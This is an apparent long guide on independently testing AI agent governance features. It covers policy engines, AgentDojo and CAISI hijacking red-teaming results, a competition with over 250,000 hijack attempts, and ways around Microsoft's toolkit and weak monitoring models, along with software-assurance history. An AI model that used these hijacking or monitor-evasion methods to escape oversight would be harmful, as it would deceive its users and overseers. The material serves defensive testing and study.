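In *Sapien*, published in October, Google researchers Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a security evaluation that excludes the model's own resistance to attack. They object that the usual method, planting injections and counting how often the agent obeys, mixes up the policy's enforcement with the model's resistance. They instead assume that an attacker fully controls the agent and can make it propose any tool call, then test whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

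Sapien is a policy engine that uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. The model drafts the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. The policy sets out which sequences of tool calls are permitted, and it can refer to earlier results. For example, it might require the agent to look up past transactions and then refund only a sender and an amount listed there.

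Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking settings. They paired every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gave 949 attack instances. Three automated checks then decided most of the outcomes:

- If the policy forbids a tool that the attack cannot do without, the attack fails.
- If the policy permits the benchmark's own recorded attack from start to finish, the attack succeeds.
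- If another AI agent, given the policy and the attacker's goal, finds a permitted sequence that works, the attack succeeds.

The researchers judged the remaining instances by hand. They also assumed that the attacker could fool any language model that reads untrusted text during the task, including those Sapien uses to check message content.

Sapien was compared with a simple list of permitted tools for each task and with no policy at all. The results cover four models on AgentDojo and one on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks in realistic software.

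| | AgentDojo attacks ruled out | AgentDojo tasks lost, of 97 | Toolathlon attacks ruled out, of 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0% | – | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 82.7–86.8% | 0–2 | 32.4% |
| Sapien | 93.2–95.2% | 1–5 | 64.6% |

"Tasks lost" is the number of tasks completed without a policy minus the number completed with one. On Toolathlon, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of the rate without a policy. Some losses came from overly exact rules. In one case, the policy required a hotel's name as the user had written it, but the database held a shorter version.

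The row without a policy serves as the comparison with the control switched off. Its 0% follows from the assumptions, because an attacker who controls the agent and faces no policy can do anything. The difference between the benchmarks matters more for test design. In AgentDojo, the attacker often needs a tool that the user's task does not, so a list of permitted tools looks effective. Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools the task requires, and the list stopped only a third of these attacks.

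Of the AgentDojo attacks that got through Sapien, 82% depended on the meaning of content, such as what a permitted message said. One attack goal, which only required the agent to output a certain sentence, accounted for 36% of the successful attacks. No check on tool calls could have stopped those attacks, because the agent's final answer is not a tool call.

These percentages describe a worst case, not how often attacks would succeed in use. They hold only if every tool call passes through the policy check, so a separate test through the host is still necessary. To reproduce them, a second team would need the generated policies themselves, because a language model writes Sapien's policies and could produce different ones from the same user requests.

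### When several sequences of actions are correct

A prepared tool call has one correct decision, but a whole run can be correct in several ways. An agent that sends the minutes may look up the colleague's address in the contacts or find it in an earlier message. A test that required one exact sequence of actions would fail some correct runs.

GitHub's *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic*, a May 2026 blog post, proposes judging a run by whether it passes through the required states. In its example, an agent opens a code editor and searches for some text. A loading screen appears in only some runs, but every successful run must open the search dialog before reaching the results.

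The method learns the essential states from 2 to 10 successful runs. It records each run as a series of screenshots and actions, then merges the runs into one graph, treating screenshots as the same state if they differ only in details such as the time of day. It uses a language model to match screenshots when image comparison is inconclusive. The method then looks for dominators, a concept from compiler theory. State A dominates state B if every path from the start to B goes through A. For example, the search dialog dominates the results, but the loading screen dominates nothing because some paths skip it.

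A new run passes if it contains all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right one. Extra states don't matter, so a run A → X → B → Y → C matches the reference A → B → C. When a run fails, the method names the missing state and gives a coverage figure:

coverage = essential states found ÷ all essential states × 100%

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, tested the method on an editor extension. The method learned from 3 successful runs and judged 25 others. In 11 of these, the researchers had planted a fault by leaving the extension out, and in 3 the agent had made a mistake. The method correctly classified all 25 as passes or failures. The agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82.2% of the time. The method was worse at finding the cause of a failure. It correctly attributed 8 of the 11 planted faults and 1 of the 3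 agent mistakes. The test covered one small, artificial scenario, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the method would do elsewhere.

For governance tests, ignoring extra states is a serious weakness. An agent that sent the minutes to the colleague and the customer's file to an outsider would reach every essential state, and the second email would count as a harmless extra. GitHub lists rules against known failures as future work. Learning from examples is also risky. If all three example runs happened to open the calendar first, the method would treat that step as essential and fail a correct run that skipped it.

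A tester can avoid both problems by deriving the expected result from the requirement and dividing it into what must happen, what must not happen, and what may vary. For the minutes, the policy must return "allow" before the email leaves, and the colleague must receive the minutes exactly once. No email may go to anyone else during the run. Everything else may vary, including how the agent finds the address and how often it consults the calendar. Another tester can then reach the same verdict even if their run looks quite different from the original.

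### Simulated and live models

A tester can also remove the variation by replacing the model with a simulated one, a small program that returns prepared responses. The host, policy and tools are real, but the simulated model proposes the same email every time. *Reproducibility*, the guide to a public benchmark for agent security, says such runs should be deterministic and recommends them for checking that an installation works. It warns that runs with a real provider can drift because of model updates, rate limits, retries and changes to the provider's service.

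The guide puts the cheap, exact checks before the expensive, variable ones. Users first run the software's own tests. They then confirm that they have the same test cases and reference results by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from each file that change if the file does. Next they run the benchmark with the simulated model, which costs nothing, and compare the output with the published summaries. The guide suggests paying for a full run with a live model only after these checks. If the live results differ from the published ones, the user has already ruled out a damaged file or a faulty installation.

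A simulated run shows how the governance feature responds to a particular call, and any change in its decision when the run is repeated needs an explanation. Only a live run can show whether a real agent would propose that call and what it would do after a block. For example, an agent blocked from emailing a file to an outsider might give up, ask the user or look for another way to send it. The tester compares rates over many live runs, and a single different outcome doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong.

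As a compromise, the tester can record a live run once and replay the saved trace of proposed calls to the policy as often as necessary, so that the policy is tested on calls an agent actually made. The trace is reliable only up to the first call on which a new version of the policy decides differently.

### Explaining a discrepancy

A result may differ from the expected one because of a fault in the product or in the test, and the Common Criteria tell evaluators to consider both. A difference between two test environments can also be the cause.

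In a small example from Johnson's account, the coding agent for the GovForge software project reported on 20 April 2026 that 1,159 tests of the backend, the part of the software that users don't see, had passed on the local machine. The latest completed run in a clean environment showed 1,152.

| | Local machine | Clean environment |
|---|---|---|
| Tests found | 1,160 | 1,160 |
| Passed | 1,159 | 1,152 |
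| Skipped | 1 | 8 |

The seven missing passes were all tests skipped in the clean environment. They needed a language model running on the same machine, and only the local computer had one, so the project's settings switched them off. The agent had reported its own results correctly, and no test had failed in either place.

Anyone who saw only the number of passes could have suspected a false report or seven failures. Both runs had recorded skipped tests separately, and these explained the difference. The runs used slightly different versions of the code because the clean run for the newest change, which added four tests of the user interface, had not yet finished. A stricter comparison would use the same version in both places.

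Explaining the discrepancy did not close the gap in testing. Johnson notes that the seven tests exercise the production code that routes requests to models. The clean environment, which determines whether a change is accepted, never runs them. A fault in that code could therefore pass the independent check, and the only evidence about that code would be the agent's own report from the local machine.

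## Why should someone other than the builder repeat the tests, and how far does that help?

People who build a governance feature are badly placed to find its faults, for four reasons:

- They tend to test what they expect to work.
- If they misunderstand the requirement, the same mistake can get into both the code and the tests.
- They gain from a pass, because it lets them release or sell the product.
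- Their adversarial tests contain only the attacks they thought of.

A second team can help with each of these problems. How much it helps depends on whether it overlooks different faults from the builders, because two teams that overlook the same fault will reach the same wrong result.

### Testing what should work

Psychologists call it a "positive test strategy" when people test an idea with cases that should confirm it instead of cases that could refute it. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) looked for this habit in two experiments where people with varying expertise tested software against its specification. Participants tended to test only the functions listed in the specification. Expertise and a more complete specification reduced the tendency but did not remove it.

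A positive test strategy, which means trying cases where the tester expects the rule to work, can weaken adversarial tests as well as positive ones. Microsoft's tutorial, for example, tries sending a forbidden email only to the one outside domain that its policy names, so the tester already expects the rule to stop it.

Bringing in an outsider does not automatically break the habit. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) had testers talk aloud as they worked, and concluded that the specification drives the ideas testers choose to test. An outside team that starts from the same specification may well pick the same cases, so it needs to be told to look for failures and given time to try inputs that the specification leaves out.

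### Misread requirements and pressure to pass

Suppose the builder of the email check assumes that customers do not count as external. The code then lets email to customers through, and the builder writes a test that expects this. The test will pass for anyone who reruns it. A second person who works out the expected results from the requirement alone might count customers as external, and the disagreement would reveal that the requirement is ambiguous.

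Any test set that comes from the same source as the feature carries this risk. Shang and colleagues, for example, built their guard and its tests from the same policy templates, so a mistake in a template could have affected both.

*Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) describes how pressure to pass arises in ordinary software companies. The in-house quality group and the developers report, at some level, to the same manager, who wants a good product but also wants it on time and within budget. Arthur and Nance argue that when these aims conflict, internal politics often overrides technical concerns. They compare the arrangement to a meat inspector working for the packing house, an example they take from a 1992 book by Lewis.

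The pressure can affect testing even when everyone is honest. A team close to its release date can stop looking for faults after the first clean run, or decide that an awkward failure lies outside the requirement. Arthur and Nance therefore want a separate organisation, with its own management and budget, to do the checking.

### Projects with and without independent checkers

Arthur and colleagues tested this advice in an experiment funded by NASA's Langley Research Center. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes how two groups developed software from the same requirements, with independent verifiers in only one group. According to Arthur and Nance, both groups checked their work, so the experiment compared independent checking with in-house checking. The researchers recorded which faults were found in each phase of development and how long the group took to remove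 them.

Arthur and Nance compared one group that had independent verifiers with one that did not. They report that the group with verifiers found errors a full phase earlier and needed half the effort to remove them. Its finished product also did substantially better in a test of correct operation. But with only one group of each kind, the group with verifiers may simply have been better. The verifiers also seem to have been extra people, so some of the benefit may have come from additional work rather than independence.

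An earlier experiment at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had much less encouraging results. *Methodology Evaluation* (Page, 1981) compared two projects that had independent verifiers with two similar past projects that had none. All four produced ground software for satellites. The verifiers examined the requirements and the design, ran their own system tests and reported what they found, but did not fix it.

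Requirements errors, as a share of all errors found from coding to acceptance, were 84–90% lower than in the past projects. Most other measures barely changed. Of all recorded errors, 15.6% and 17.5% were found only after acceptance testing began, compared with 18.2% and 23.0% in the past projects. In operation, the software had more errors per thousand lines than the average for this kind of project.

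The two projects also cost about 85% more than the past pair for the same amount of code. The verifiers added only 16–18% to the development effort, but the developers had become less productive, partly because they had to deal with the verifiers. Page noted that this was the organisation's first attempt at the method, that it had made many mistakes, and that the method would probably be worth the cost on larger projects or where reliability mattered more. The verifiers worked in a different part of the same contractor as the developers, so the separation was incomplete.

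Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) later studied independent verification over several releases of the Space Shuttle's flight control software and concluded that it was valuable.

The two experiments had different results for cost and for the quality of the finished product, but in both the verifiers were good at catching problems in the requirements. Arthur and Nance single out ambiguous and unclear statements, which a fresh reader should be best at finding. Reading the requirements for a governance feature also takes little effort. An outsider can write down the expected result of each case before seeing the builder's tests, then compare that list with the builder's.

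### New attacks from a second team

The clearest figures on new attacks come from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute tested agents for hijacking, in which planted text makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. The agents used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the time one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

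CAISI first ran the attacks that come with the AgentDojo benchmark, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then devised new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the benchmark's office tasks and measured them on other office tasks, so that a high score could not come from fitting an attack to the test tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three settings, although the red team had not designed them for those.

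An outsider who only reran the published attacks would have confirmed the 11% figure. The increase to 81% came from new attacks tailored to the model, which the developer's own red team might also have found if given the time and freedom to try. The evaluation is therefore more direct evidence for devising new attacks than for using outsiders. It also measured the model's own resistance, with no governance feature to stop the agent's actions.

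The second team improved the benchmark as well as the attacks. CAISI's staff fixed several bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios and added more serious goals for the attacker, such as stealing large amounts of a user's data. They often got the agent to pursue these new goals.

CAISI also measured the effect of repeated attempts by trying each attack 25 times, using five attacker goals that ranged from sending a harmless email to theft and extortion. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. Testing each attack once can therefore understate the risk when an attacker can easily try again.

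About a year later, CAISI helped to analyse a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so a single success does not show that a model was easy to hijack. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

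### A developer's claim: 26.67% against 0.00%

Microsoft's own figures for its Agent Governance Toolkit illustrate why an outside check would be useful. The project's introductory page, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, reports a violation rate of 26.67% for agents with safety rules only in their prompts, and 0.00% with the toolkit's enforcement.

Microsoft explained the first figure in a blog post in April 2026. Its staff used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, and based them on a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The 26.67% could be either 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts or 16 of all 60. Microsoft also says that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which suggests 12 of 45. On the same basis, 0.00% would mean that none of the 45 succeeded.

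The two percentages leave out the 15 valid prompts, so a toolkit that blocked everything would also have scored 0.00%. An outside tester would want to see how many of them went through.

The tester would also want to know whether one team wrote both the toolkit's fixed rules and the prompts, because that team could reach 0.00% just by making sure that some rule covered each prompt. An outsider who followed Microsoft's published instructions for reproducing the benchmark could confirm the two percentages, but would be using the same 60 prompts, with whatever gaps they have.

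According to Microsoft's own post, as of April 2026 the toolkit checked each tool call separately and could not detect a series of permitted calls that together did harm. An outside team looking for gaps could therefore start with sequences such as reading confidential data and then sending an external email.

Running many in-house tests does not make up for this. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* mentions more than 9,500 tests, but a team that overlooks an attack can overlook it in every test it writes.

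Gooding (2026) reported in *Microsoft Releases Open Source Toolkit for AI Agent Runtime Security*, written for the security company Socket, that the toolkit had no third-party audits as of 7 April 2026, five days after its release. Microsoft had also published no independent validation of the toolkit's classifier for telling legitimate tool calls from hijacked ones. Gooding pointed out that Microsoft has a large commercial stake because it sells several of the agent products the toolkit is meant to govern.

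*Agent Governance Toolkit*, a later review by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that outside red teamers have since published ways around the toolkit's enforcement. A perfect score on Microsoft's own prompts could not have ruled out such bypasses. The review cites no formal audit.

### Do separate checkers make separate mistakes?

Software engineers argued over this question in the 1980s in connection with N-version programming, a technique in which several programmers write the same program without consulting one another. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The technique is fully effective only if the versions fail on different inputs.

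Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Twenty-seven advanced students at two universities each wrote a program for an anti-missile system from the same specification. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

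The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some of the joint failures came from equivalent logical errors, which different programmers had made because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Other joint failures came from seemingly unrelated errors that the same unusual inputs exposed.

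Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), objected that the students had used casual methods and tested their programs too little. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

Around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study of six programs had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led study of 20 programs had tested this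 and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. It used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics was among its researchers.

The reply includes failure rates from both experiments. The last row below adds a rough estimate of how often at least two out of three programs would have failed together if their failures were independent. If each program fails at a rate p, that estimate is about 3p².

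| Failures per million inputs | Knight and Leveson | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| One program, on average | 700 | 6,000 |
| Three programs with majority voting | 40 | 200 |
| Three programs, if failures were independent | about 1.5 | about 110 |

Voting still cut failures by a factor of about 18 in one experiment and 30 in the other. But if the failures had been independent, the factors would have been nearly 500 and about 55, respectively. The shortfall evidently varies a lot between cases.

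Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied, and did not say that nobody should use N-version programming. They acknowledged that all the university experiments had limitations, including using students instead of professional programmers. However, one participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program with faults that coincided with those in the program of a student with no professional experience.

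These experiments concerned people writing programs, but the reply also cites evidence about testing. In a study of eight program versions, Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. The reply suggests that people who write tests probably make the same mistakes as people who write programs. If so, an outside tester is most likely to miss the faults that the builder missed.

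### How much a second checker adds

A formula shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose that two checkers each miss a share p of the faults, and that r is the correlation between their misses. At r = 0, one checker's misses are unrelated to the other's, and at r = 1 both miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is:

joint miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The term p² is the share that both checkers would miss if their misses were independent, and the rest is the excess due to correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a find as 0, each checker's result has a variance of p(1 − p). Multiplying this by r gives the covariance, which equals that excess.

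The table shows the results for two checkers that each miss 20% of faults.

| Correlation r | Share of faults both miss | Second checker's miss rate on faults the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second checker still finds 80% of all faults, but only 40% of those the first checker missed. To bring the share of faults that both miss back down to 4% at this correlation, each checker would have to miss only about 7.5% of faults instead of 20%.

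Even a weak correlation matters when misses are rare, because p², the chance that two independent tests both miss, is then tiny. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a correlation of a few hundredths would be enough to explain why three programs with voting failed roughly 27 times as often as independent programs would have.

Two teams that test the same feature cannot tell how many faults they have both missed. Suppose the feature has 100 faults and each team finds 80. If their misses are independent, both teams will find about 64 of the same faults, and both will miss about 4. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, those numbers rise to 72 and 12. The teams can see only the overlap in their findings, and a larger overlap looks reassuring even though, in this example, it comes with more missed faults.

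A standard way to estimate the total number of faults is to multiply the numbers found by each team and divide by the number found by both. In the correlated case this gives 80 × 80 ÷ 72, or about 89. The teams have found 88 different faults, so they would conclude that about one was left, when there are 12.

Planting faults avoids this problem, because whoever planted them knows the total. If each checker misses 20 of 100 planted faults and both miss the same 12, then r = (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 = 0.5. The result applies to real faults only if the planted ones resemble them.

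The same formula gives the rate of false allows for two guards that check a live agent's actions, if an action goes ahead only when both allow it. But false blocks increase, because either guard can stop a permitted action. If each guard wrongly stops 5% of permitted actions and their errors are independent, the pair will stop 9.75%. Similar guards tend to make the same errors, so a pair of them causes fewer extra false blocks than two different guards but also adds less protection.

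### AI systems as checkers

Developers increasingly use AI models, often several at once, to check software and other models. One component of Microsoft's toolkit asks different models the same question and takes a majority vote, to defend against tampering with an agent's memory. As with N-version programming, the vote gives its full benefit only if the models make different mistakes.

The developers of aegis-core, a governance runtime for AI agents, tested it in nine rounds using two sessions of the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 (AEGIS Labs, 2026). One session attacked the software and the other repaired it, and they swapped roles after each round. The testing produced about 50 findings. More than 30 led to fixes, and the developers postponed six that needed design changes. At the end, all 353 tests passed.

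AEGIS Labs calls the two sessions independent and argues that confirmation bias is lower when one session writes a fix and the other tests it. The attacking session seems to have been useful, given the number of findings. But both sessions ran the same trained model, so they may miss the same faults even when they swap roles. No other model or human attacker took part in the nine rounds, so we don't know how many faults both sessions missed. Anyone can rerun the 353 tests in about two seconds, but a rerun only checks that the software still passes the tests these sessions wrote.

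CAISI's repeated attempts give some idea of how consistently one model behaves. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of all 25 failing would be less than one in a billion. But the average success rate after 25 attempts was only 80%. The model probably resists some attacks almost every time and gives in to others almost every time. Rerunning it therefore adds much less new information than the same number of independent runs would. CAISI measured resistance to attacks, not the ability to find faults, but a model that reviews the same code repeatedly may be just as consistent in what it overlooks.

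Using a different model should help, though the competition data suggest that different models also share weaknesses. CAISI reports that some families of attacks worked across many models and scenarios, possibly because the models have similar weaknesses in how they follow instructions. But Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* mentions 95 attacks that succeeded against one openly available model, Qwen-3-VL-235B, and against none of the closed models. Models' weaknesses therefore seem to overlap partly, to a degree that depends on the kind of attack.

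Attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Suppose a company uses a cheap, easily fooled model to check for hijacking by reading the same emails as its more resistant agent. An attack that fools the agent would probably fool the monitoring model too. A fixed rule about recipients does not have this weakness, because it does not interpret the text of the email.

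The unsorry project, in which AI agents write mathematical proofs for a computer to check, had its claims tested in a fresh environment. In June 2026, before the project's first full release, verifiers made new copies of the code, reran the most important checks and looked for ways to evade them. agenticsnz (2026), which runs the project, reports that they found sufficient support for all six claims about its readiness. They also recorded several weaknesses:

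- The project claimed that one of its checks raised false alarms in fewer than 20% of cases. The original figure of 12.5% was one false alarm in eight cases, with two cases still undecided. With all ten decided, the rate was exactly 20%, which met the project's own criterion for failure, as its documentation already admitted. A repair on the same day then reduced it to zero.
- A verifier deliberately corrupted a file, and the tool that was supposed to validate it still awarded a "Platinum" grade.
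- The project's account wrongly credited one run of an automatic clean-up tool with sparing an active claim on a task. At the time in question, there was no claim for the tool to spare.

The verifiers needed no unusual insight to recalculate a percentage, try a bad input and compare the dates of two events. agenticsnz calls the verifiers independent but does not identify them, and it published their verdicts in the release that depended on a favourable result. Readers can still check the findings because the record includes the calculations, commands and code versions.

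### Which differences between checkers help?

People who work separately can still fail on the same cases. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the two groups of students were at universities about 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other, yet every set of correlated failures involved programs from both universities. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not have reduced these failures much.

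Withholding the builder's design from outside testers removes one source of shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson criticised the UCLA study for giving its programmers a 64-page specification that included the algorithms. The UCLA researchers had noticed that the programmers generally followed the diagrams from top to bottom. An outside tester should likewise receive the requirement but not the builder's design or tests. Some shared mistakes can still remain. Knight and Leveson's own specification left the design open, and their programs still failed together.

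Changing the method of attack has produced a much larger measured effect. In the CAISI evaluation, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81% with the same model, benchmark and type of task. A second team with only a few days should therefore probably rerun enough of the builder's tests to confirm that its installation works, then spend most of its time devising attacks for the particular feature.

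The choice of inputs also matters, because joint failures tend to occur on the same difficult inputs. For the email agent, these might include a mixed list of recipients or a harmless-looking email sent after the agent has read a confidential file. A second team is more likely to find what the builder missed if it lists its own difficult inputs before seeing the builder's tests than if it adds another hundred ordinary cases.

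## How does software assurance organise independent testing?

Software assurance aims to justify confidence that software does what it should. Its standards specify who may test a product, who chooses the tests and who pays for them. They also call for more testing, and more independence between testers and developers, where a failure would do more harm. The schemes for aircraft and security products require tests of abnormal or hostile input as well as ordinary use, so they are useful models for testing an AI agent's governance features.

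### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) defines independent testing in IEEE 1012, its standard for verification and validation. The current edition (IEEE, 2025), approved in November 2024, covers systems, software and hardware and sets requirements by "integrity level", which rises with the harm an error could do. An annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) divides independence into technical, managerial and financial types. NASA's software handbook uses the same division. The last column of the table applies these three types to an agent that may send email only inside the company.

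| Kind of independence | What it requires | How the email agent's testers could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The testers took no part in development, and they form their own understanding of the problem | They accept the builder's view that customers are not "external", so they never test email to customers |
| Managerial | An organisation outside the project chooses what to test, how and when, and reports its findings without the builder's approval | The product manager tells them to postpone the test of a failed policy service until after the release |
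| Financial | An organisation outside the development team controls the testing budget | The developers run late and spend the testing money on finishing the product, so the adversarial tests never happen |

Testers can lose one kind of independence and keep the others. For example, an outside company may have its own engineers and choose its own tests, yet depend on the developer to renew its contract.

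Technical independence also covers tools. Under the 2004 edition, testers should use their own tools, but they may share compilers or simulators with the developer when a separate version would cost too much. They must then check that the shared tool doesn't hide errors. Suppose, for example, that both teams use the developer's test mail server, which silently drops any message with two recipients. Both would conclude that the feature had blocked an email addressed to both a colleague and an outsider. A tester could discover the problem by sending such a message straight to the server.

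IEEE's annex describes five common arrangements and rates each kind of independence as rigorous, conditional or minimal.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
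| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, working alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical arrangement where an error could cause deaths or large financial losses. The verifiers in Page's NASA experiment were internal testers because they worked in another part of the developers' company. A red team employed by an AI company is also internal, but it is closer to embedded if it shares the developers' managers and procedures.

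### Independence on the Space Shuttle

In the early 1990s, the US National Research Council studied how NASA developed and checked the Space Shuttle's flight software. One chapter of that study, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, describes several groups that checked the software, none of which was independent in every respect.

Each company that developed flight software had an internal checking team. At IBM, for instance, the checkers and the developers reported to different parts of the company. NASA also hired two other companies, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, to examine the software. Both had their own engineers but reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. The study classed this as the modified arrangement and considered it only partly independent, because one organisation directs and funds both the developers and the checkers.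 For financial independence, IEEE's annex requires only a separate testing budget. The study's stricter view seems right where the head of the development programme can cut that budget.

The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, so the Shuttle programme's managers could not give it orders. Its weakness was that the programme provided part of its funding for this work. The US Navy separated the roles more fully on its Trident submarines, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it.

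Limited money also affected what the checkers examined. Intermetrics concentrated on the ascent and descent software, and looked at other parts only when the programme identified a pressing issue. Focusing on the most critical functions is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but an unnoticed fault elsewhere would not have prompted a closer look.

The study recommended more checking, whatever the cost, when an undetected error would be expensive, especially if the software had changed a lot and the deadline was critical. It observed that tight deadlines and budgets can instead push managers to cut the checking. A company rushing out a new version of an agent faces the same pressure, which is the practical reason for keeping the testing budget outside the product team's control.

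The US Air Force told the study's committee that independent checkers had found errors that everyone else would have missed, and that their mere presence made developers more careful. But it had also found that the further the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. The study gives no figures for any of these effects. IEEE's integrated arrangement seats outside testers next to the developers to shorten the delay, but the testers may then adopt the developers' assumptions.

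Several layers of checkers did not find every problem in the Shuttle and International Space Station software before flight. NASA reports that new analysis methods, tools and perspectives revealed more problems well into operation.

### Normal and abnormal inputs in aircraft software

Companies that want approval for software on commercial aircraft usually follow DO-178C, a standard from the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that the standard assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. The standard sets no objectives for Level E software, whose failure would not affect safety.

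DO-178C combines normal-range tests with robustness tests. Normal-range tests give the software valid inputs, including those at the edges of the permitted range, and take it through the changes of state that occur in ordinary operation. Robustness tests use invalid values, corrupted or missing data, abnormal start-up conditions and changes of state that the requirements forbid. If a function accepts altitudes from 0 to 50,000 feet, normal-range tests might use 0, 25,000 and 50,000. Robustness tests might use −1, 50,001 and a disconnected sensor. The requirements have to define the right response to each, such as marking the reading as invalid.

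Robustness tests check how software handles problems such as faulty sensors and corrupted data, while adversarial tests check how it handles an opponent who studies it and picks the most damaging input. For the email agent, a robustness test could use a malformed address or an unavailable policy service, and an adversarial test could use planted text that tries to make the agent forward a customer's file. An agent needs both kinds of test because an attacker may deliberately cause an ordinary fault.

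The number of objectives rises with the level. In the NASA paper *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway counts 63 at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A. Other published counts differ slightly, depending on the counting method. Level A is stricter than these similar totals suggest, partly because the higher levels require more of the objectives to be met "with independence". In DO-178C, this means that someone other than the person who produced an item verifies it. Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of the reasoning behind the standard includes separate arguments about independence at Levels B and A.

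This is a weaker form of independence than IEEE's, because a colleague from the same team, with the same manager and budget, can provide it. Even a small company could apply it to its agent's policy by having one person write a rule and another derive the tests.

Before regulators recognised DO-178C in 2013, Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error, although critics had often attacked the standard's previous edition. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 complicated that record, since the software largely worked as designed but the design was dangerous. In both crashes, an automated flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it false readings.

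DO-178C aims to show that software is correct. Holloway identified its assumption that a separate safety process makes sure the requirements are safe. Testers of governance features also depend on the requirements being safe. However thoroughly they test the email agent against "no external recipients", they won't find harm that the agent can do through internal email.

### Repeating and extending the developer's tests

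The Common Criteria offer the closest established model for reproducing both positive and adversarial tests. A developer submits a product with a security target, a document that defines the product's exact version, configuration and claimed security functions. An evaluator outside the development team then follows a fixed sequence of steps. Suppose the product is the email agent's recipient check and the developer has supplied 200 tests.

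The evaluator first confirms that the product and its settings match the security target, and that the product is correctly installed and in a known state. If in doubt, the evaluator reinstalls the product by following the supplied guidance. The developer must also provide test equipment equivalent to its own, so that differences in results are less likely to come from the equipment.

Next, the evaluator repeats a sample of the developer's tests. The methodology sets no percentage, but the evaluator must justify the sample's size and composition. The sample should represent every distinct part of the developer's testing, such as different interfaces, hardware and test methods. The developer does not learn in advance exactly which tests the sample contains, and ideally someone other than the evaluator picks them.

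The guidance's general rules advise against random selection, because a sample should be representative, but its instructions for repeating developer tests allow it. An evaluator can satisfy both by sorting the tests into groups, such as internal recipients, external recipients and service failures, and drawing at random from each group.

A simple calculation helps to judge the size of a random sample. If a share f of a large set of results cannot be reproduced, the chance that a sample of n tests includes none of them is:

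chance of missing the problem = (1 − f)ⁿ

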